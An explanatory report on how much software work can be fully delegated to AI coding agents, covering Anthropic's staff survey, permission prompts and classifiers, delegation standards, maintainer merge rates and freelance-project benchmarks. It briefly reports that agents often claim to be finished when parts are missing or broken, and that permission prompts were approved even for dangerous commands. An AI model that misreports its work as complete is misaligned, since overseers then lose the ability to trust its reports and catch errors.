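# How much work can be fully delegated to AI coding agents, and how long they run without human input

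## What it means to delegate a task fully to a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools in a loop until it stops. The tools let it read and edit files and run commands, so a developer can describe a task in ordinary words and get back a finished code change. Earlier assistants, such as the 2021 version of GitHub Copilot, completed the line or block a programmer was typing. An agent can take on the whole task, so software teams have to decide how much work to delegate and how long to let an agent run before a person checks on it.

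Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, surveyed its engineers in August 2025. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that more than half of those who responded said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. It also reports that the longest unbroken run of agent actions in an average session had roughly doubled over the preceding six months. What we can conclude from either figure depends on what counts as fully delegating a task.

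### The loop inside a coding agent

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) breaks a coding agent's loop into four steps. First, the harness, which is the program around the model, sends the model the task description and a list of available tools. Second, the harness searches the model's reply for tool calls. In a tool call, the model writes a tool's name and settings in a fixed format to request one action, such as editing a file or running a command. Third, the harness carries out the action, in some cases after asking the user for permission. Fourth, it adds the result to the record of the conversation and sends the whole record back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

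A turn is everything the agent does from a human message until it next stops. A session is the whole exchange between a person and an agent, and it can contain one or more turns. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, the typical session had about four turns, and each human prompt led to around ten actions on average. Sessions in *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of almost 18,000 sessions from developers who chose to publish their logs, also alternate between prompts and responses.

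Some of those logs also contain subagents, which are helpers that the main agent starts for one part of the task. Each subagent keeps its own record and returns only a summary, so a person following the main conversation does not see every step it takes. In long sessions, when the record grows too large for the model, the harness also replaces older parts with a summary, which can leave out an instruction the user gave early on.

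An agent's loop ends when it replies without calling a tool, whether or not the code works. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 41% of developers said they often saw agents claim to be finished when parts were missing or broken. The usual remedy is to check the result automatically. Developers write tests, which are small programs that run the code and compare its behavior with what it should do, and the agent keeps working until they pass. Anthropic calls this a verification loop in its Claude Code glossary and warns that without one, the agent alone determines when the work is finished.

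### One bug fix, from request to merge

Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on Claude Code describes a small repair call by call. The user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, a file of login code.

1. The agent runs the test suite, and three tests fail.
2. It reads auth.ts.
3. It reads the file that contains the tests.
4. It edits auth.ts.
5. It runs the tests again, and all three pass.

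The agent then reports that it has fixed the bug, and the loop ends. By the definitions above, this is one turn with five tool calls. The same guide counts four turns because it uses "turn" to mean one pass through the loop. Anyone who compares published turn counts has to check which meaning each source uses.

So far the fix exists only in the user's own copy of the code. To add it to the shared code base, the user or the agent opens a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. A person can step in at several points between the request and the merge.

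A user can ask a coding agent for a plan before it makes its first edit. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the code and proposes changes, but normally cannot edit the source until the user approves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans.

During the run, the harness may show permission prompts. In manual mode, Claude Code shows them before file edits and shell commands, so the login fix would trigger three, one for the edit and two for the test runs. A user who has marked the test command as trusted would see only the edit prompt. People push back far less on these prompts, approving 97% of them. In auto mode, which Anthropic has been making the default since August 2026, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions and blocks the risky ones, so the login fix would normally run from start to finish without a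 prompt.

Anthropic compared the two arrangements using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product. The testers were also not working on their own code, so developers with something to lose might do better. Even so, an approved prompt is weak evidence that anyone checked the action.

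The user can also interrupt the agent without being prompted. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, pressing one key stops the agent immediately, and a typed correction reaches it as soon as the current tool calls finish. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), compared with 34% who named a risky or destructive command.

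Sometimes the agent stops to ask the user for something instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 35% of the stops Claude Code made on its own were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 12% were to request missing credentials or access. Unlike supplying a password, choosing an approach takes back some of the delegated work, because the user is making part of the design.

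Once the turn ends, the user can read the report, inspect the edit, send a follow-up or restore the files to an earlier state. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes this as the usual way to work on short tasks, with the user directing each turn. A reviewer, often someone other than the user, can also comment on the pull request, ask for changes, reject it or merge it.

### Three standards of full delegation

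Full delegation means handing over a task and using the result without supervising the work. People disagree about how much a person may check the result before it is used. Under a no-look standard, nobody looks at it, although machine checks may run. A glance standard allows a quick look at the summary, the list of changed files or the test outcome. A result-review standard allows a careful review of the finished change, but not of the steps that led to it. Robbes and colleagues assume the result-review standard when they describe the ideal case, in which a developer hands over an entire task and then reviews the change as if a human colleague had written it.

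The login fix can end in several ways, with the same five tool calls and the same final code each time.

| How the login fix ends | No-look | Glance | Result review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests pass and the change merges automatically | Delegated | Delegated | Delegated |
| A developer sees that only auth.ts changed, then merges | Not delegated | Delegated | Delegated |
| A colleague reads every changed line, then merges | Not delegated | Not delegated | Delegated |
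| The user studies the edit at a permission prompt, then merges without another look | Not delegated | Not delegated | Not delegated |

The last case may take less human time than the one above it, but it meets none of the standards because the user supervised a step. This distinction matters more on larger tasks than on a fix of a few lines, because approving each step of a larger task means staying at the keyboard for hours, while a review of the result can wait until the next morning.

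Surveys rarely specify which standard they mean. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked staff "what percentage of your work you could currently fully delegate to Claude" without defining "fully delegate". Anthropic acknowledged that respondents may have taken it to mean anything from no verification (the no-look standard) to light oversight (the glance standard). Two engineers who both glance at changes like the login fix could therefore give different answers, because one counts the fix as fully delegated and the other doesn't.

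Result review, the most permissive of the three standards, checks the code but not the actions the agent took while writing it. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving a trace in the finished change. Claude Code can restore files the agent edited, but it cannot undo the agent's changes to a remote database or a live service. Result review therefore suits tasks whose only lasting effect is the change under review. That probably includes the login fix, but it excludes a repair to a live customer database.

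### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses a separate scheme that sorts agents into five levels of increasing autonomy, based on what the user does while the agent works, and names each level after the user's role.

An operator fixing the login bug would do the planning and most of the work, and ask the agent for help such as a suggested line of code. A collaborator would share the planning and the work with the agent, and could take over at any moment. When the user is a consultant, the agent leads and asks the user for knowledge or preferences, such as which of two login rules the company intends. The consultant can request changes but may not be able to take direct control. An approver deals with the agent only when it cannot proceed alone, because it needs a password, has failed, or has reached an action that requires a signature.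 An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on simple, well-scoped tasks. To measure the level, they propose that an evaluator first run the agent with no user involvement, then add involvement round by round until the agent reaches a set success rate. The least involvement needed to reach that rate determines the level.

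The five roles do not settle whether a person has fully delegated a task. They describe the user's involvement during the work, so a user who only observes a run can still review the result line by line afterward. They also classify how a tool works, not how it is used in a particular session. Claude Code always lets the user interrupt and correct it, so it falls short of the observer level even in sessions where the user never does. Wu and colleagues included the five roles in a draft of their survey, but pilot participants struggled to interpret them, so they switched to a five-point scale from close supervision to independent work.

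### Capability, practice and prudence

People often make claims about delegation without distinguishing between what agents can finish alone, what people let them do alone, and what it is sensible to let them do alone. Each requires a different kind of evidence.

Controlled tests measure what an agent can do without help, while usage logs and surveys show how much autonomy people give agents in practice. Anthropic compared the two in February 2026 and concluded that there was a "deployment overhang", its term for models being capable of more autonomy than users give them. It cited an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete software tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Almost all Claude Code turns were far shorter. Anthropic cautioned that the two numbers are not directly comparable, because METR's hours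 measure how long a person would need and the length of a turn measures how long the agent ran. A 50% success rate also doesn't justify leaving an agent alone on a task where failure would be serious.

How much people delegate to agents also changes for reasons unrelated to capability. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the answers, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. Most of the variation remained unexplained, and the sample was not representative, but the kind of task clearly mattered less than the person delegating it. Default settings also matter, since the switch to auto mode removed most permission prompts for many users without changing the underlying model.

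Whether full delegation is prudent depends on how much harm an error would do, who would bear it and whether anyone could undo it. Osmani (2026) observes in *Agentic Code Review* that a solo developer with no users and a team with a ten-year-old application face different problems. Feng and colleagues would keep the user as operator for high-stakes expert work. They see a case for making the user an observer mainly where the agent works in a closed environment, or where human intervention would make the result worse. Developers' own habits are a poor guide to what is prudent. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

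The same distinctions apply to the login fix. An agent can complete it, and a user in auto mode lets it do so. Accepting the change without reading it may be good enough on a hobby project, but on a bank's website someone should read it before it merges, because an edit that passes all three tests could still let the wrong person in.

By late 2026, agents were routinely writing code. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that agents started more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September, up from 17% in March. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of review software, in which 47% said their organizations relied on agents to review the code those agents had written.

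Counts like these describe how people use coding agents, but they don't show how much of the work people delegated in full. Finding that out requires measuring the share of tasks that people delegate, under a stated standard, and then the length of tool-call chains, which are runs of consecutive tool calls without human input. A long chain can still end in a wrong result, so it is also necessary to estimate how reliability changes as tasks get longer. Where errors remain likely, delegation depends on catching them. That requires sorting tasks by how well their results can be checked, then building checks that would replace a human reviewer.

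## Asking engineers what share of their work they can hand over

The claim that engineers can delegate at most a fifth of their work comes from one multiple-choice question. Anthropic asked 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were its most capable models, to "Estimate what percentage of your work you could currently fully delegate to Claude" (question 20). Respondents chose one of five bands: 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% or 80–100%. More than half chose 0–20%. Anthropic's write-up does not give the exact share or the breakdown across the other four bands.

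The same engineers said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work on average, and recalled using it in 28% a year earlier. This is compatible with the share of work they said they could hand over, because using Claude includes asking it to explain an unfamiliar file, which 42% of respondents did every day. When explaining their delegation answers, engineers said they worked with Claude step by step and checked its output, particularly on complex or high-stakes code.

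The usage question also offered only 20-point bands. To get 59%, Anthropic must have assigned a number to each band, probably its midpoint, and averaged the results. It could have done the same with the delegation answers but published no such average.

### What respondents had to decide for themselves

Besides the undefined "fully delegate", two other parts of the question are open to interpretation.

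The phrase "your work" could mean a share of tasks, of hours or of whatever the respondent thinks matters most. An engineer who hands over many small fixes and keeps one long design project would give a high answer when counting tasks and a low one when counting hours. The phrase also leaves unclear whether to include work that engineers do only because Claude makes it easy. Respondents estimated that they would not otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work, such as building extra dashboards and small tools. Multiplying that by the 59% usage figure suggests that about 16% of all their work was new in this sense, although a product of two averages is only a rough guide. Much of this extra work may be easy to delegate, so including it could move a respondent into a higher band.

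The answer also depends on how people read the word "could". Someone who could hand over half their work, but keeps some of it because they enjoy it, should answer 40–60%. If they instead report how much they usually hand over, they will pick a lower band. The questionnaire didn't ask which reading people used, although they could explain their choice in an optional follow-up question.

### Who answered

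Anthropic posted the survey in several internal Slack channels, which brought in 68 responses. It also chose 20 teams from the organizational chart and messaged five to ten people in each. Of the 207 people it messaged, 64 (31%) responded. Anthropic acknowledges that people with strong views about Claude, good or bad, were probably more likely to take part.

The survey asked respondents for their name and team, so their answers were not anonymous. Anthropic warns that this may have led employees to overstate how much its product helped them. That pressure would normally raise the delegation answers, so it does not explain why so many were low. Some engineers may instead have understated how much they could delegate because they were uncomfortable saying, under their own names, that a model could take over most of their work.

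Honest respondents can also misjudge their own work. Wu and colleagues cite a trial in which experienced open-source developers believed AI tools had sped them up, when they had taken 19% longer. Those developers were judging tasks they had just done. Respondents to Question 20 had the harder task of estimating what would happen across their whole job if they stepped back.

### Calculating an average from one band

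Even if every answer was accurate, the published result is consistent with a wide range of averages. Anthropic says only that "more than half" of respondents chose 0–20%, so suppose that 55% did and that the other 45% chose higher bands, but we don't know which ones.

The average is lowest if everyone in the bottom band meant 0% and everyone else meant 20%, the bottom of the next band, which gives 0.55 × 0 + 0.45 × 20 = 9%. It is highest if everyone in the bottom band meant 20% and everyone else meant 100%, which gives 0.55 × 20 + 0.45 × 100 = 56%. Less extreme assumptions also give very different averages.

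| Assumption about the answers | Average share of work |
|---|---|
| 55% mean 0%, 45% mean 20% | 9% |
| 55% mean 10%, 45% mean 30% | 19% |
| 55% mean 10%, the rest spread evenly over the four higher bands, at their midpoints | 32.5% |
| 55% mean 20%, 45% mean 100% | 56% |

More than half of respondents chose the bottom band, so the median answer, the middle one when all answers are ranked from lowest to highest, cannot be above 20%. On the assumed figure, as many as 45% of respondents thought they could hand over more than 20% of their work.

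A manager who wants to know how much of a department's work could go to agents needs the average share, weighted by how much work each person does. The survey doesn't provide that average. More lopsided answers would have narrowed the possible range. If 90% of respondents had chosen the bottom band, for example, the average would have to lie between 2% and 28%. It would be guaranteed to be 20% or less only if every respondent had chosen that band.

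### How a band became a limit

The wording had already shifted slightly within Anthropic's own report. The detailed section says that more than half of the engineers could fully delegate 0–20% of their work, while the summary at the top attributes this to "most employees", although the survey covered only 132 people. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* then said that workers could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks. This leaves out everyone who chose a higher band and changes "work" to "tasks", although the survey provides no evidence that engineers measured their work in tasks.

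Anthropic presented the figure as current in its 2026 Agentic Coding Trends Report, although the answers were at least four months old and described models it had since replaced. It had cautioned in its original report that the patterns might already have shifted as newer models came out. The figure is best quoted with the date of the answers and the models they described.

In question 24, respondents predicted what share of their work they could fully delegate 12 months later, using the same five bands. Anthropic's report does not include their answers. Those 12 months ended in August 2026, so repeating question 20 now would show how much the answers have changed and how accurate the engineers' predictions were.

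### Later surveys asked different questions

Anthropic has since surveyed its staff about other things. In March 2026 it asked 130 employees how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model. The Decoder reports a median estimate of four times as much, and adds that Anthropic believes the true figure is somewhat lower. This estimate doesn't measure delegation, because an engineer can produce four times as much while still checking every line.

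The same goes for the share of code that Claude writes, which Anthropic's leadership puts at more than 90%, including scripts and experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers directing and reviewing that code instead of typing it. Some of it would count as fully delegated under the result-review standard, but code that an engineer steered while the agent was writing it would not count under any standard.

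Another Anthropic survey came closer to the original question by asking about 9,700 Claude users, not only programmers, how much of their work AI could already handle. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* gives 33% for the 30–60% band, 14% for the 60–90% band and around 4% for the entire job. Those figures do not support the headline, because they add up to 51% of users who put the share at 30% or more, not at half or more. Only 18% were clearly above half, and the other 33% could have meant anything from 30% to 60%. The survey is also not a follow-up to the staff survey, since AI can "handle" a task that its user still supervises closely.

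Anthropic's usage records from 2026 do show agents doing far more. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculate that by August agents were working six hours in interactive sessions for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, which suggests that much of it went unread.

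However, much of the work still depended on people. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input. The share of interactive sessions that employees devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Hours of agent activity therefore don't measure what share of the work people handed over, because a closely supervised hour counts the same as an unsupervised one.

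### What developers elsewhere report

In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues studied developers with at least three years of professional experience. Between August and October 2025, about the same time as Anthropic's survey, they watched 13 developers use agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others about their most recent agent task, rather than asking for a percentage.

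All 13 kept some control over how the agent built the software. Nine were working within their own expertise and carefully reviewed every change. Three were working on unfamiliar tasks and did not necessarily read the code, but they closely watched the agent's decisions and the program's output, and two of them refused its requests to install packages. One wrote the code himself and used the agent mainly for explanations. None of them fully delegated the work, even under the result-review standard. A survey that asked only about code review might have counted the three working on unfamiliar tasks as heavy delegators.

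The 99 survey respondents said they had to modify the agent's code about half the time, an average of 3.0 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). They still rated agents 4.7 out of 6 for suitability to the task and 5.1 for how much they enjoyed working with them. Huang and colleagues conclude that experienced developers value agents as collaborators and do not hand work over completely.

If anything, their sample should have leaned toward delegation. They emailed 4,141 people who had been active around AI-related projects on GitHub, including the pages for the coding tools Claude Code and Cursor. Only 6% replied, and the researchers acknowledge that they deliberately sought people who liked AI. These people still kept tight control, which is good evidence about experienced developers in autumn 2025 but weaker evidence about late 2026, after a year of new models.

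Wu and colleagues have more recent data, from August and September 2026. They used a five-point scale to measure how much autonomy developers actually gave their agents. An earlier survey of 448 Microsoft developers, which they cite, asked how much autonomy people would accept. Neither scale converts into a share of work, because a developer who lets an agent work independently on documentation may spend one hour a month on it or twenty.

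The survey shows why a single question about checking is not enough. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Many developers also found supervision mentally demanding, even though most said agents had reduced their workload. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, more than half of the responses were requests for agents whose actions are limited, visible or easy to undo. Better models alone may therefore not raise the share of work that people delegate.

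Getting trustworthy answers was difficult. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203. They dropped 251 because the respondents had finished a 20-to-30-minute survey in under 13 minutes. Five submissions contained text saying they came from bots or language models, and one person's answer to an open question began "A strong survey response would be:". Most of the final sample came through social media posts and referrals, and the rest through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research.

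### METR's look inside Anthropic

An outside evaluator with access to internal records could in principle give a better estimate than a survey. From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team studied employee surveys, staffing data and internal results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

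Those estimates concern how quickly models improve, not how much work staff hand over. AI could double the pace of research even if engineers supervised every step. The estimates are also uncertain, since the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies.

Outsiders cannot check most of the underlying evidence to see which is closer to the truth. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to say when a finding depended on redacted material, and it lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, defended the redactions in a letter to a British parliamentary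 committee in December. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), White says the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers, but accepts that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

METR has also criticized an Anthropic staff survey. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on the answers of 16 employees when it judged the research abilities of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In its May 2026 review of the same risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the small sample and the questions' framing and level of detail, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. The August 2025 survey had a larger sample, but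 it used five wide bands and an undefined term, so some of the same objections could apply.

### Wording a better question

A better survey would ask about particular pieces of finished work. Epoch AI, a research group, did something similar when it asked workers in general how much they had revised each AI output before using it. Workers used 66% of outputs with minor revisions or none, but only 6% with no changes. These answers are easier to interpret than an estimate of what someone could delegate, but they do not measure supervision, since a person may check an output carefully without changing it.

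For coding agents, the question could begin: "Think of the last ten tasks you finished at work, with or without a coding agent. How many fit each description?" The options would follow the three standards of delegation:

- I did the task without an agent.
- An agent worked on it, and I approved, corrected or redirected its steps.
- An agent did it alone, and someone read the whole result before we used it.
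- An agent did it alone, and someone only glanced at the summary, the list of files or the test outcome.
- An agent did it alone, and nobody looked at the result before we used it.

Suppose an engineer's answers for ten tasks are two, three, two, two and one. She fully delegated 10% of her tasks under the no-look standard, 30% under the glance standard and 50% under the result-review standard. If she could not have delegated more, she could truthfully have chosen any of the three lowest bands in Anthropic's survey, depending on which standard she took "fully delegate" to mean.

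The survey should also ask roughly how long each task would have taken by hand. If an engineer delegated five half-hour tasks and supervised five that would have taken four hours each, she delegated half of her tasks but only 11% of her work measured in time. To find out what she could have delegated, the survey should separately ask whether she would have used the results of the supervised tasks with less checking, and if not, why not.

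Respondents should be able to answer anonymously and give exact numbers instead of bands. Surveyors should publish the full distribution of answers and use the same wording in later surveys. METR (2026) used identical wording for past, present and future when it asked technical workers how much AI increased the value of their work. Respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR has reasons to think the estimates are too high. Its own staff, who knew about earlier gaps between perceived and measured gains, gave the lowest answers of any group. METR can still ask the same question in March 2027 and compare the answers with the forecast.

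Even precise answers would show only what work engineers accepted, and an engineer who merges changes without reviewing them may be merging mistakes. A second survey a month later could ask how many of the same ten tasks had needed fixes, although it would miss errors that nobody had noticed yet.

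## Grading finished work against what a client or maintainer would accept

More than half of the engineers in Anthropic's survey estimated that they could fully delegate 0–20% of their work. Researchers can also measure this share by giving agents whole tasks and counting how many of the results are usable as delivered. That count depends on which tasks the researchers chose, who judged the results and how strict the judges were, but not on how engineers interpret "fully delegate".

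An acceptance rate also differs from the share of work a team can delegate. Suppose an agent produces acceptable work on 30 out of 100 tasks, and nobody can tell beforehand which 30. Under the result-review standard, a developer who reviews every result has fully delegated those 30 tasks, but she must fix or redo the other 70. Under the no-look standard, she would put the 70 bad changes into use along with the 30 good ones.

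### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainer

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used coding benchmark built from 500 real problem reports, or issues, in 12 open-source projects. An agent receives an issue and the project's code as it stood at the time and writes a patch, which an automated grader then tests. The people who maintain these projects look at more than tests, so passing on 60% of the issues doesn't necessarily mean a model can resolve 60% of real issues.

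METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the benchmark's test results with maintainers' decisions. METR recruited four active maintainers from three SWE-bench projects: scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; Sphinx, a documentation generator; and pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 issues. Most of the patches had passed the tests. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. The maintainers worked on GitHub as usual and either accepted each patch or requested changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

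The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only about 68% of them. METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68% to adjust for this noise in reviewers' decisions. After this adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests.

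For someone deciding what to delegate, the unadjusted rate is more useful, because a team can only use a patch its own reviewer accepts. METR's published counts imply that the five models passed the tests on about 56% of the issues on average. The unadjusted rate at which maintainers would merge the patches was 34.9 points lower, so they would merge the patch as delivered on about 21% of issues. The 56% average includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which passed the tests on only about a third of the issues.

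Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch did not fix the issue or contained bugs, it broke other code, or it worked but was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional passing patches failed on code quality, so its merge rate was hardly higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, while GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. A reviewer can usually fix ugly code with an edit. A patch that passes the tests but breaks something else is more serious under a no-look standard, because it becomes an escaped error, a mistake that passes every check and reaches use.

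The agents were at a disadvantage because each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their patches after a review. METR thinks better prompting or feedback would fix many of the rejected patches, and does not claim that the models were incapable of mergeable work. Other parts of the design favored the agents. The maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally require, and the tasks were small, with the original human fixes changing about 17 lines on average.

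The calculation also assumes that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that developers write the tests in a pull request to confirm one particular change, so the tests can reject a different solution that works equally well. METR checked 27 issues and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch, and correcting for that error rate made little difference.

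Newer models have since been tested against similar standards in FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition that combines difficult tasks with the standards of a production code base. Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained* reports Anthropic's June 2026 figures for the hardest group of tasks: 29.3% for Claude Fable 5, 13.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for GPT-5.5. Cognition selected these tasks for their difficulty, so the scores don't measure how much ordinary work the models could complete to that standard. But the best model scored about five times as high as the worst, so an acceptance rate is of little use without the model's name.

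### What happens to agents' pull requests

Outside experiments, people merge most of the pull requests that agents open. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) tracks these pull requests in public GitHub repositories. It also examines 230 merged pull requests from May 7 to June 5, 2026, in repositories that belonged to an organization or had at least ten stars.

| Agent | Pull requests merged | Merged ones with a human reviewer | Median time to merge |
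|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 91.5% | 33.3% | 25 minutes |
| OpenAI Codex | 87.1% | 38.7% | 11 minutes |
| GitHub Copilot | 80.5% | 78.3% | 43 minutes |
| Cursor | 66.4% | 87.5% | 4.3 hours |
| Devin | 61.3% | 41.7% | 17 minutes |
| Jules | 43.3% | 37.5% | 1.2 hours |

These merge rates are far above the 21% in the maintainer study, and better models are only one possible reason. The maintainers saw every first attempt that passed the tests. In everyday use, a developer can correct the agent several times, discard bad results and open a pull request only for a version worth keeping. The developer may also own the repository and merge the change without an independent maintainer's approval.

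Amplifying found that 44.3% of the 230 merged pull requests had no review on GitHub from anyone other than the author. Some of these may still have had a careful reading, because the count leaves out authors who read every line before merging their own pull requests. It also treats a colleague's approval as a review even if the colleague never opened the change. The Codex pull requests were merged a median of 11 minutes after opening, which leaves little time for careful review of anything but a small change and suggests that many got a glance at most. With only 230 pull requests across six agents, the differences between agents could easily shift in another month.

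The agents' traces are also incomplete. Robbes and colleagues describe how researchers find agents' work on GitHub by searching for the agents' configuration files, commits (saved sets of changes) that name an agent as co-author, and branches whose names start with a prefix such as "codex/". Some agents have a setting that controls whether they sign their commits. An agent that works on a developer's own computer under the developer's name may leave nothing to find, and researchers can't search private repositories, where most companies keep their code. Amplifying warns that some of its counts can vary by 30 to 40 percent between runs for such reasons.

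A merged pull request shows that someone accepted the change, but determining how much the developer steered the agent beforehand requires session logs.

### Sessions with a person at the keyboard

Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 is the largest attempt to judge their results. The company could not see whether people later used the code, so it had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each transcript and decide whether the user had achieved their goal. The model also rated the evidence, and a session counts as a verified success only if the model judged it successful and found at least one hard signal, such as passing tests, a commit or pull request that matched the work, or the user saying it worked.

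The model also rated how well each user seemed to understand the task, regardless of job title. An accountant who has never written Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce would rank as an expert. Anthropic then compared sessions that matched in type, month, subject and estimated value. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or above.

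A session without verified success may still have succeeded. The user may have tried the program by hand and been satisfied, leaving no evidence in the transcript. About 14% of sessions were for planning or exploring existing code, and another 13% produced analysis or prose, so many of them had nothing to test or commit. By the looser measure, 77% of novice sessions and 91–92% of the others at least partly succeeded, and the rest failed outright. Most sessions fell between failure and verified success, and the published rates do not show how many of these fully succeeded and how many only partly did.

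Some of the gap between novices and experts may come from how Anthropic measured it. Anthropic judged expertise partly by what a user asked Claude to verify. A user who asks for tests also creates the evidence required for verified success, so the expertise and success ratings are not independent. Similarly, Anthropic says managers may have scored slightly higher than software engineers because they are more inclined to confirm that they got what they wanted.

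These rates of verified success do not measure full delegation, because users guided the agents. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counted as done. Their contribution seems to have mattered most when things went wrong. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of sessions with failed tests, errors or a frustrated user, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

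The work most likely to be fully delegated is missing from the sample. Anthropic excluded "headless" runs, in which a user or another program gives Claude Code a single prompt, and agents built into automated pipelines through its software development kit. It describes this non-interactive use as a substantial share of activity. Including it could raise or lower the success rate, because automated jobs may be simpler but have no one to step in when they go wrong.

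### Whole projects for a client or an employer

To test how well an agent works unsupervised, researchers have to give it a whole job and no help. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, did this with paid freelance projects. Their *Remote Labor Index* (2025) measures how many of these projects an agent can complete at professional quality.

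The *Remote Labor Index* contains 240 projects in 23 fields, from architecture and video animation to data analysis and web applications. According to Epoch AI, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. Scale AI gives medians of about 11.5 hours and $200 per project. An agent gets the client's brief and input files and must produce the finished deliverable. Human evaluators compare the result with a paid professional's version, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge that a paying client would accept the agent's work.

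When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives July 2026 scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Early press reports put Fable 5 at 16.1%. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explains in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects, and that the score would be 14.6% if the model had failed the remaining 22. The later 15.8% matches 38 successes out of 240. All of these scores predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

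The researchers also gave the agents a better setup. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, each agent had up to 24 hours per project and a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticized the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. The spending limit per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, 新智元 reports. The sixfold rise since October 2025 therefore reflects the critic and larger budgets as well as stronger models. It still counts as progress in delegation, because no person took part in the revisions.

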